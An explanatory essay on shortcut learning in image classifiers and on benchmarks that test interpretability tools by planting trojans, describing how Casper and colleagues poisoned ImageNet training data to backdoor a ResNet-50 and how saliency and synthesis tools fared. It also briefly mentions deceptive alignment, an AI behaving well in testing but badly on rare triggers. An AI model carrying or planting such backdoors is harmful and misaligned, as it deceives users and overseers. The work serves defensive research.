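To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and trained a network on each set. The overall rate was 5% in every set, but they varied how the cases were split between the sources.

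| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two sources | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the usual kind of test. When the original sources had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on those sources. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. How much the shortcut worsened their reading of X-rays from elsewhere is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes the estimates in the last column imprecise.

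Training and testing at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

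A similar problem appeared in networks for detecting COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their comparison X-rays from a collection of children aged 1 to 5. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could separate the two groups by age.

### Cues that nobody checks

Once someone suspects a cue, an ordinary test set may be enough to reveal the bias. Zech and colleagues scored each hospital separately and saw that the network performed much worse than it had overall, where it scored 0.931. They could do this because they knew where every X-ray came from. But ImageNet has no record of which photographs contain forks, so a developer would have to think of forks first and then label the photographs that contain them.

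There are also too many possible cues to check. Pairing ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 1,000 common objects gives a million possible associations. If the misleading cue is a combination of two objects, there are about 500 million possible associations. ImageNet has only 50,000 validation photographs. Collecting more photographs would help with the common combinations, but *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) argues that any finite set of pictures covers only some aspects of the visual world.

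A developer who finds that a classifier uses a cue still has to decide whether it should. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. Zech and colleagues note that a network with this kind of shortcut could also do well at other hospitals, which follow the same practice. It could still miss the condition in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated. Testing on an outside dataset would not reveal the fault unless that dataset included enough untreated patients.

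### Cues that people cannot see

Some cues escape notice because people can't see them. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified photographs of faces far better than chance using only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the top left corner, which showed no face. Cropping out the object like this can show that a dataset contains a hidden cue, but not whether a network trained on the whole picture uses it.

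Cameras and image software also leave traces in pictures. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that the camera model and compression method affect which pictures a network treats as similar. A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), argues that networks learn these traces because the traces correlate with what the pictures show. For example, captioned web photographs about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those about plots of land.

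To test this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues planted a correlation. They defined 22 JPEG compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training picture, using the setting for its class with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures became more sensitive to compression as the probability rose. With strong correlations, its accuracy fell on the original validation pictures. Its accuracy rose on validation pictures compressed in the same way as the training pictures, so a developer who had only those pictures would have concluded that the network was improving.

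The natural correlation between compression and class in ImageNet is much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found only mild sensitivity in a network trained on the original pictures. Their experiment shows that a hidden cue can mislead a test, but not that compression causes many errors in ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

Hidden traces also make datasets harder to compare. Torralba and Efros trained a program to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, and they took this as evidence of bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger collections from the internet, and their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while 20 human experts averaged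 45.4%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of this success to differences in the pictures' original resolution, which leave traces even after resizing. When they grouped pictures automatically by content, the groups matched the three collections little better than chance, which suggests that the collections differ less in subject matter than the 84.7% implies. But grouping by content puts beaches with beaches and dogs with dogs, so it could miss a small but consistent difference in how each collection shows them. A network could also use traces of resolution as a shortcut if they correlated with the labels.

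### Searching without a dataset

Casper and colleagues argue that developers need tools that don't depend on a dataset. A saliency method can mark a fork only in a photograph that contains one, and slice discovery can group only errors that the classifier makes on the available pictures. Casper and colleagues add that if the user already has pictures that expose the fault, examining how the network handles them may work as well as an interpretability tool. Feature synthesis starts from the network instead. To make an adversarial patch, for example, a program repeatedly adjusts random pixels to raise the score for a chosen label when the patch is pasted onto different photographs. If the network associates forks with that label, the patch may come to look like a fork, even if the user has no pictures of forks.

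The argument is strongest for failures that involve something missing from the available data. It is weaker for biases like the horse tag, which was visible in a fifth of the horse photographs and was exposed by a saliency method. It also doesn't fit the fork trojan perfectly, since Casper and colleagues made that trojan from photographs already in ImageNet. A user with the validation set could in principle find the ten or so forks that the network classifies as cicadas, but would have to notice what those pictures have in common.

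Few synthesis tools are completely independent of data. Most of those that Casper and colleagues tested use ordinary photographs as backgrounds or to select which parts of the network to study. One of their own tools pastes pieces of photographs onto other photographs, so it can find only features that occur in its stock of pictures. Two others use an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. A generator makes the results look more natural, but the range of images it can produce depends on its training data. If that data contains few forks without food, the generator may rarely produce one, and a tool that uses it may miss how the classifier responds to a lone fork.

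Image generators can also reproduce hidden correlations. Stojnić and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of ImageNet classes made by the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. The classifiers were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced traces of compression and resizing from its own training pictures.

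Tools without a generator avoid this problem, but their images are often hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues warn that people may struggle to describe a synthesised feature, or may recognise something in it when the network is responding to a different pattern.

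## The case for planted features as tests

If a feature synthesis tool applied to a food classifier produces a patch that looks like a fork, a developer can check the finding by running the classifier on photographs of forks without food. Such checks can't reveal what the tool missed. If tool A reports 20 associations and tool B reports 40, and 15 from each are confirmed by checks, A has raised fewer false alarms. But nobody can tell what share of the classifier's biases either tool found, because the total could be 30 or 3,000. If experimenters have planted 12 associations, they can count how many of the 12 each tool helps people find.

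### Why Casper chose trojans

Filan asked Casper why he tested tools on trojans rather than on how well the tools predict a network's performance on new data or a different task. Casper answered that experimenters know what the trojan is, so they can easily check a tool's output against it. He added that trojans are convenient to work with and that finding them resembles the debugging developers do in practice.

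Planted features are convenient because experimenters can use almost any feature as a trigger and attach it to any label. Casper wanted the triggers to be novel and distinct so that he could tell whether a tool had recovered them. Choosing the labels at random also helps, because it makes the trigger harder to guess from the label. An expert who knows that an unclear patch makes a network answer "pasta" may see a fork in it because forks go with pasta. A cicada doesn't suggest a fork, so an expert who sees a fork in a patch for "cicada" probably got the idea from the patch.

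Finding planted features resembles a problem that developers face in practice. Casper remarked that they constantly encounter features that cause unexpected outputs, in the form of dataset biases. The task also suits researchers' existing tools. He said that many of these try to show which features make a vision network give a certain answer, but few can predict whether a network will be good at mathematics.

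Casper has another reason, which goes beyond image classifiers. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing but badly in response to some rare input. Casper told Filan that searching for that input is very much like searching for a trojan's trigger.

He also wants researchers to compare their tools on the same task. He argued that competing on shared tests led to a great deal of progress in image classification and reinforcement learning, and that this has happened much less in interpretability. In his master's thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper (2024) blames the slow progress of practical tools partly on a lack of clear and consistent criteria for judging them. Comparing tools takes less work with a trojaned network, because experimenters train it once and can then apply as many tools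 as they like. Some earlier tests of saliency methods required several networks or a specially made dataset.

However, the experimenters do not know everything that produces a given label. Filan gave Casper an example in which 1% of the training data consists of pictures of Filan's grinning face labelled "dog". He said it would be odd for a synthesis tool to produce the face, because the usual way to get the answer "dog" is to show the network a dog. A tool that produced a dog would correctly show what makes the network answer "dog", but it would still fail the test. Casper liked the point. He replied that synthesis tools can at least look beyond the user's data, but conceded that a search may never find the most insidious failures.

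Some tool builders later ran into this problem in a contest described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). Teams looked for triggers in the network that Casper's group had made the year before. One team found that when it only maximised the score for a label, the label's natural features tended to obscure the trigger. Two other teams penalised images that resembled the target class. The penalty helps in a test, where teams know there is something else to find. A developer could use it on an ordinary network, but would not know whether anything was left to find once the obvious features were gone.

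### How the experimenters planted the triggers

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, continuing its training for two passes (epochs) through an altered version of ImageNet. They put all the trojans into the same network, including 12 they described in the 2023 paper and four they kept secret for the competition. The triggers were varied, and all were things most people would recognise.

For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, onto one training photograph in 3,000 and gave that photograph the target label. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the photograph's area. They varied its colours, added noise and placed it at random. They also blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to the sharp edges of a pasted square, and they would have been wrong about what they had planted.

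Style trojans use style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the colours and textures of another picture and is meant to keep the original shapes. A photograph might come out looking as if it were made of jellybeans. The experimenters again altered one photograph in 3,000 for each trojan. Casper told Filan that the technique is hard to apply consistently, since the new style sometimes wipes out the object and sometimes hardly shows.

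For the natural feature trojans, which involve only relabelling, they ran an object detector, a separate network that locates objects in pictures, over the training photographs. They adjusted the confidence required for a detection until the detector selected about one photograph in 1,500, and gave those photographs the target label. They used objects that are not ImageNet classes, which avoids the competing label that complicates the tennis ball example. Some overlap remains, because ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, though none called "apple".

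Half of the patch and style trojans are universal, so the trigger should work in any photograph. The other half are class universal and should work only in photographs of one source class. For example, a green star should make the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should not change the label of a goose. Casper and colleagues included class universal trojans because some failures of neural networks come from new combinations of features rather than a single feature.

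A class-universal trojan needs extra training images. If stars had appeared only on wallets, every image with a star would have been labeled "orangutan", and the network could have learned that a star alone means "orangutan". So for every wallet with a star, the experimenters added a star to a photograph of something else and kept that photograph's original label. The probability that an image with a star was labeled "orangutan" was then only about 0.5. It was 1 if the image also contained a wallet and close to 0 if it didn't, so the network had to use both the star and the wallet.

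The table lists the 12 trojans that the 2023 paper describes.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any photograph | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any photograph | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
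| Elephant skin | Style | Any photograph | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any photograph | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any photograph | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any photograph | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

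The success rates are 92.0% to 98.0% for patches, 82.0% to 100% for styles, and 30.8% to 42.8% for natural features. The four secret trojans also used natural features. The competition report gives their success rates as 17.6% for a chair, 24.2% for a spoon, 32.2% for a carrot and 40.0% for a potted plant.

The natural features had the lowest rates, although the experimenters altered twice as many photographs for each one. Casper offered two explanations in the interview: the object detector made mistakes, and real objects come in many shapes, positions and orientations. A fork, for example, may be thin, half hidden under food or seen from the side. A smiley patch always shows the same picture at roughly the same size, which makes it a highly available cue in the sense of Hermann and colleagues.

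The differences among the natural features probably mean little. Each success rate, like the fork's, probably comes from only about 33 validation photographs. That would make the standard error for the fork about 8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap between the fork and the donut, but not the gap between the fork and the patches.

After the fine-tuning, the network's accuracy on clean validation photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower, equivalent to 1,450 more errors on the 50,000 photographs. The trojans can explain only a small part of this drop. Clean photographs contain no patches or altered styles, and at the rates above the eight natural features would cause about 90 errors, or less than 0.2 points. Most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps the extra training, so the altered network differs from the original in more ways than the experimenters intended.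 A developer who had both networks might well notice the drop, but would not learn from it that forks were a trigger.

### The fork in numbers

The experimenters relabelled about one in 1,500 of ImageNet's training photographs, roughly 850 pictures of forks, as "cicada". A typical class has roughly 1,300 photographs, so about 40% of the pictures labelled "cicada" during the fine-tuning showed a fork and presumably no insect. For a universal patch trojan, the equivalent figures are about 430 pictures and 25% of the target class.

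These shares are much larger than the 1% in Filan's example, if we read that figure as a share of the "dog" pictures. A tool that searches for whatever makes the network answer "cicada" therefore has a better chance of finding the fork than his example suggests. But cicadas are still more common than forks in the class, and a tool asked to show what a cicada looks like to the network would be correct to show cicadas.

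Relabelling the photographs also removed them from their original classes. Many were presumably pictures of food, so the experimenters may have weakened the natural bias linking forks to food, which they were imitating. The size of this effect depends on how many forks the detector missed, because those photographs kept their old labels. Each of them was also a counterexample to the rule that a fork means "cicada".

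The planted feature is a little less certain here than with a patch, because the detector may have mistaken some spoons or tongs for forks, and the network would then have learned to associate those with cicadas as well. When Filan asked to look through the altered pictures, Casper said he had not yet shared them. He had also held back the code that produced them, because details of the detector might have helped competitors guess the secret triggers.

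Forks also come with plates, tables and food. A network trained on 850 pictures of meals labelled "cicada" might partly associate meals with cicadas. Photographs of meals without forks kept their food labels, which should have led the network to rely on the fork, but may not have done so completely. Casper reported that, for the fork trojan, one synthesis tool produced something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes that resembled the tines of a fork. People shown the image chose "bowl" from the list of possible triggers. Casper thought that the spaghetti had distracted them from the stripes, but spaghetti may really have raised the network's score for "cicada". Someone could test this by running the network on pictures of spaghetti without forks.

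### Why natural features may be the most realistic

Casper and colleagues write that natural feature trojans "may be the most realistic of the three types to study". The forks were already in the photographs, at various sizes and angles, so the network cannot use traces of editing as a cue. As Casper had argued in the interview, the network learns the planted association for the same reason it would learn a natural one.

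Patches and styles are less realistic, and Casper told Filan that they make a photograph somewhat unlike anything that would cause trouble in practice. He kept them anyway, partly for variety and partly because each has its own use. The experimenters know exactly where they put a patch, so a program can compare its position with the region that a saliency method marks. The style trojans turned out to be very hard for synthesis tools to recover, which makes them a challenge for future tools.

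All three types have triggers that people can see and name. Casper described this as more for convenience than on principle, since he wanted people to judge the tools' output. The test therefore leaves out hidden cues like the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

In natural feature trojans, the photographs are realistic but the labels are not. If a picture of pasta with a fork on the plate is correctly labelled "pasta", a network could learn to use either the pasta or the fork. If the same picture is labelled "cicada", nothing in it justifies the label, so to fit it the network must use the fork, use something else in the scene, or memorise the picture.

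### Other planted biases

Researchers had planted biases in image datasets before, in some cases to test tools. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested whether their own tool and saliency maps could show how much each network relied on the caption.

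To judge the tools, the researchers first needed to know how much each network relied on the captions, which they estimated by testing the networks on photographs without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one trained on captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, the balance varied from network to network. Planting a correlation in the data therefore does not guarantee that a network will use it, so Casper and colleagues needed the success rates of their trojans to know whether the network had learned them.

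Several of the experiments on shortcuts use Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In their version, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. A network with standard training classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly when the groups were weighted by their share of the training data, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *AIM* (2025).

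Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, goes further by making the planted cue a better predictor of the training labels than the object itself. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. The colour predicted it 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Networks trained in the ordinary way were 87.4% accurate on the training data and 17.1% accurate on the test data. A rule based only on colour would have scored about the same, so the networks were evidently relying mostly on colour.

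Researchers built Waterbirds and Colored MNIST to test whether different training methods would stop a network from using a cue. They knew the cue, so they could directly measure how well the network performed without it. Casper's group tested whether a tool could help people find a cue they did not know about. A dataset with two classes and one obvious cue is less suitable for this because there is little to search through. The trojans are in a network with 1,000 labels that has also learned many ordinary features.

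### What the designers claim for the test

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their test is limited. Their three types of trojan do not cover every kind of feature that can make a network fail. They used only 12 trojans and relied on multiple-choice questions, so the results may depend on how they designed the survey. The test applies only to tools meant to help people understand a network, and they recommend other benchmarks for features that people cannot interpret. They also want researchers to apply the tools to real problems.

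In the competition report, Casper and colleagues concede that not all real bugs are likely to resemble trojans, but argue that a test with trojans offers "a basic sanity check". Any sound tool should pass a sanity check, so failing one counts against a tool more than passing counts in its favor. Suppose 95% of the tools that are good at finding natural biases would pass, along with 50% of the tools that are not. A pass would then multiply the odds that a tool is good by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and a failure would multiply them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

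In the 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues are more cautious about failures, writing that it is unclear how far a failure should count as strong evidence against a tool. One of their concerns is that trojans may be easier to find than real bugs because networks tend to learn them strongly. But that would make a failure stronger evidence against a tool, since failing an easy test is worse than failing a hard one. Their other concerns do support caution. If an awkward survey question or an unusual trigger can defeat a good tool, perhaps only 60% of good tools would pass. If half of the other tools still passed, a failure would multiply the odds that a tool is good by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is a small change. Filan's objection is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because a tool that faithfully showed what a dog looks like to the network would fail to show his face.

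## How debugging tools performed on planted triggers

Most tests of saliency methods on planted cues are easier than real debugging, because the experimenters supply pictures that contain the cue and the method only has to mark it. Even so, results have been mixed. Feature synthesis tools have a harder job, because they must produce the cue without being given such pictures.

### Saliency methods on backgrounds and backdoors

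In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a misleading background by pasting every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and forests without animals, it separated the two with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to associate each background with its animal.

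Adebayo and colleagues produced maps with 15 saliency methods and compared each with an ideal map that marked all of the background and none of the animal. Their similarity score is 1 for identical maps and was almost exactly 0 for random noise. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. In a second comparison every method scored at least 0.78, and they concluded that the maps do identify the background. But they built the second ideal map partly from the method's own map of the background without the animal, so a method could score well just by being consistent. The method with the highest score, 0.98, had scored 0.075 in the first comparison.

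Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's answers and saliency maps from three methods. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the network had no faults, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second network's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway. For networks with other faults, participants relied mainly on whether the answers were right.

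In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, and the maps for those pictures looked much the same as when the labels were right. Casper's group made the fork trojan by relabelling pictures too, so a developer who inspected maps of individual training pictures might not notice anything odd. The comparison is loose, though, because the pictures Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled had nothing in common, whereas nearly all the relabelled fork pictures contained a fork.

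Some methods failed a more basic test, in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers. The maps from guided backpropagation and several similar methods hardly changed. Those weights link a fork to a particular label, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot show which label the fork supports.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether a tool's pictures look different when something is wrong with the network. They compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones, which differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. They computed an anomaly score for each photograph by dividing the average distance between the abnormal network's picture and the 12 normal networks' pictures by the average distance among the normal networks' pictures. They counted a network as detected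 if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

Six of the abnormal networks had backdoors triggered by a pattern of altered pixels. Denain and Steinhardt trained four others on sets in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the pictures had the number of the correct class printed in the corner. In a second test, they used 40 photographs with the cue and 40 without it. The AUC in this test is the probability that a random photograph with the cue has a higher anomaly score than a random one without it. An AUC between 0.4 and 0.6 is indistinguishable from chance.

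| Tool | Backdoored networks detected | Printed-number networks detected | AUC for backdoors | AUC for printed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.37–0.93 | 0.39–0.77 |

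The first four tools are saliency methods. Caricatures are synthetic images that show what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph, and their AUC depended heavily on which layer it was.

The saliency methods were almost perfect at picking out photographs with a backdoor trigger and much worse with the printed numbers. The printed number is the more natural cue, because it agrees with the correct label and the picture still shows the right object. A developer who had tested these tools only on backdoors would have overestimated them. The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect, since half of them altered 30% to 50% of the training data. But a stronger cue didn't always make detection easier. For integrated gradients, the AUC fell from 0.82 when 10% of the training pictures had a printed number to 0.42 when all of them did.

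A high AUC shows only that the map differed from the normal networks' maps, not that it marked the trigger, and a developer may not have normal networks to compare against. Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they treat failures as strong evidence against a tool and successes as weak evidence for it. None of the five tools detected any of the three networks trained without any images from one of the classes.

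### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Casper and colleagues measured directly whether a map marks the trigger. They took 100 photographs containing patch triggers, such as the smiley, and applied 16 saliency methods to two trojaned networks, a ResNet-50 and an older design called VGG-19. They made a mask with a 1 for every pixel inside the patch and a 0 for every other pixel. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and this mask.

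A perfect map scores 1, and a map unrelated to the patch's position scores about 0. The patch covers about 8% of the picture. A map that marked exactly half of the patch and nothing else would score 0.69, and one that marked the whole patch plus an equal area elsewhere would score 0.67.

The baseline for comparison was an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. It marks the details of a smiley as it does those of any other object. If a saliency method cannot beat it, examining the network has not helped to locate the trigger. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods beat it on average, but only modestly.

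Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the score for a label falls. This suits a patch trojan, since covering the smiley removes the whole trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. If a photograph contains two forks, for example, covering one leaves the other in view, and the score may barely fall.

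A map that traced only the smiley's eyes, mouth and outline would score poorly on correlation with the mask because it would cover little of the patch, but a person would recognise the smiley at once. In a revision of their paper, Denain and Steinhardt describe the same results more favourably, saying that most of the methods could roughly locate the trigger. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues say that the result doesn't necessarily make the methods useless, but that the edge detector is not hard to beat.

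Filan found it embarrassing that the methods could not point to a cartoon smiley. Casper agreed that the failures were troubling, given how much work had gone into saliency research. He added that the methods have other uses, such as showing whether a hiring program's decision about an applicant depended on race.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also scores saliency maps by how well they mark a planted trigger. Its designers altered 10% of the training pictures, a far larger share than Casper's group did. They also checked that the trigger could completely change the network's predictions. The check matters because a network might use only part of a trigger, and a map that correctly marked only that part would then lose points.

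### How feature synthesis works

Feature synthesis reverses the procedure used in training: the network stays the same and the program adjusts an image. To find a patch δ that makes a network answer "cicada", a typical tool maximises

average of log p(cicada | photograph x with δ pasted at position t) − λ·R(δ)

over many random photographs x and positions t. Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the label. R(δ) is a penalty that is larger for less natural patches, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Averaging over many photographs and positions rules out a patch that works only because of what was already in one picture.

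The penalty is needed because a patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 adjustable numbers, and many of the settings that raise p look like coloured static. Suppose a patch of static gives p = 0.99 and has a penalty of 5, while a picture of a fork gives p = 0.3 and has a penalty of 1. If λ is zero, the static scores higher, since log p is −0.01 for the static and −1.20 for the fork. If λ is 0.5, the fork scores higher, with a total of −1.70 compared with −2.51 for the static.

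A picture of a cicada would score even better. If it gives p = 0.9 and has the same penalty as the fork, its total is −0.61, and no value of λ would put the fork ahead. Filan raised this problem using the example of pictures of his face labelled "dog".

Casper replied that the better synthesis tools find more trojans because they have better priors, built-in assumptions about what a feature should look like. An image generator provides a prior for realistic pictures, but Casper conceded that a generator trained on a dataset might be little better at finding triggers than the dataset itself. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a realistic cicada fits a prior for realism as well as a fork does.

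Pasting the patch onto other photographs may help a little, because the patch fills only a small part of the picture and has to outweigh everything else in it. The smiley almost always produces its target label, "bullfrog", and a small picture of a real bullfrog might be less reliable. The fork has less of an advantage, since its success rate is much lower.

### Nine synthesis tools

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two they had developed. The tools differ mainly in what they adjust and how they avoid producing static.

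| Tool | What the program adjusts | What keeps the result from looking like static |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | The pixels of a trigger and the area it covers | Penalties on the trigger's size and strength |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version | The strengths of wave patterns that add up to an image | The balance between coarse and fine waves |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version | A small network that turns a pixel's position into a colour | The smooth shapes that such a network tends to draw |
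| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a patch | A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Robust feature-level adversary | Numbers inside an image generator | The generator's training on real photographs |
| Robust feature-level adversary, new version | The weights of the generator | The generator's training on real photographs |
| SNAFUE | The choice of a real picture | The use of real pictures only |

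TABOR comes from computer security research. Its developers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results for small triggers before adapting the tool to their own triggers. For the style trojans, which affect the whole picture, they let TABOR change every pixel and relaxed its penalties.

Feature visualisation constructs a whole image instead of pasting something onto a photograph. The image is made to strongly activate one neuron, meaning one of the numbers that the network computes. Casper and colleagues ran each version in two ways, which is why the table has seven rows for nine tools. One way used the score for the target label as the neuron, and the other used neurons from the layer just before the scores. To choose these, they doubled each neuron's value in turn on validation photographs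 and selected the ten that raised the target's score most.

A robust feature-level adversary is a patch made with an image generator. The original tool makes one patch at a time by adjusting the generator's internal activations. The new version adjusts the generator's weights instead, so the generator can then produce many different patches quickly.

The other new tool is SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings). It uses synthetic patches to look up real pictures that affect the network in a similar way. Casper and colleagues developed it because synthetic patches are hard to interpret.

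SNAFUE starts with ten patches made with an image generator. It runs these patches and about 265,000 ordinary pictures through the network and records the numbers in the layer before the scores. It then measures how similar each ordinary picture's numbers are to each patch's, giving less weight to patches that worked poorly and to numbers that varied widely from patch to patch. After excluding pictures for which the target label is among the network's top ten answers, it takes the 300 most similar. It pastes each of these onto 50 photographs and keeps the ten pictures that raise the target label's probability most.

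Leaving out those pictures answers part of Filan's objection, because it removes real cicadas. But it may also remove the trigger, since a trojaned network may give the target label to a picture of the trigger alone. In one version of the test, Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's stock of pictures. SNAFUE included the right trigger among its final ten in only two of the four cases.

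### What people saw in the images

For each tool and trigger, Casper and colleagues generated 100 images and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They then surveyed 1,000 English-speaking adults who do small paid tasks online. They ran ten surveys of 100 people each, one for each of the nine tools and one that showed the images from all nine together. Nobody took more than one survey, so a participant could not learn a trigger from one tool's images and recognise it in another's.

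For each of the 12 triggers, the participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The options were pictures for the patch and style triggers, and words for the natural features. The researchers picked the wrong options to be similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Each survey also included a question with an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong.

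No single tool led people to the right trigger even half the time. SNAFUE, the two tools that make patches with a generator, and the CPPN version of feature visualisation applied to the target's score did best on average. TABOR and the Fourier versions of feature visualisation did worst and showed no compelling sign of success. Images of inner neurons were less useful than images of the target's score. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a network usually detects a trigger through many neurons at once, and many of the chosen neurons had little to do with the trigger.

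The survey that combined all nine tools had the best overall result, though its lead was not statistically significant. The competition organisers later gave the record as 49%, presumably from this survey. Casper and colleagues take the result as a reason to use several tools together, since each tool succeeded on different triggers. But participants in this survey also saw nine times as many images, which may explain part of the improvement, if it is real.

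No tool helped people recognise the styles. If the participants in the combined survey only guessed on the four style triggers, they must have averaged about 67% on the other eight. The styles had far higher success rates than the natural features, so a strongly learned association is not always easy to find. Most of the tools that did well on other triggers paste a small patch into a picture, while a style changes the whole picture. This may explain why those tools failed on styles, but it doesn't explain why the Fourier and CPPN tools did, since they construct whole images.

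Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with text. They used CLIP to measure how similar each synthetic image was to the eight options, and converted the similarities into a confidence in each option. CLIP's average confidence in the correct option was lower and less consistent than people's success rate. These measures are not quite the same, because if CLIP gave 30% to the right option and 10% to each of the others, it would pick the right option every time but score only 30%. The result is still a reason to keep using people, which makes the test expensive to repeat.

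The surveys did not explain how the tools work. Casper told Filan that people who understood the tools would probably do better, so he thinks the scores are probably a lower bound.

### The 2024 competition

Casper's group then invited other researchers to beat these results in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024. According to its web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers offered $4,000 for beating the 49% record and $1,000 for each of four secret triggers. To compete for the record, a team submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known triggers, and the organisers showed them to 100 people in the same kind of survey.

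Four teams produced featured entries. Casper and colleagues report that Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record. Moore and colleagues came second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. The 12 triggers were already public, so a team could have adjusted its method until the right features appeared. The secret triggers are therefore a better test of whether a method can find something unknown.

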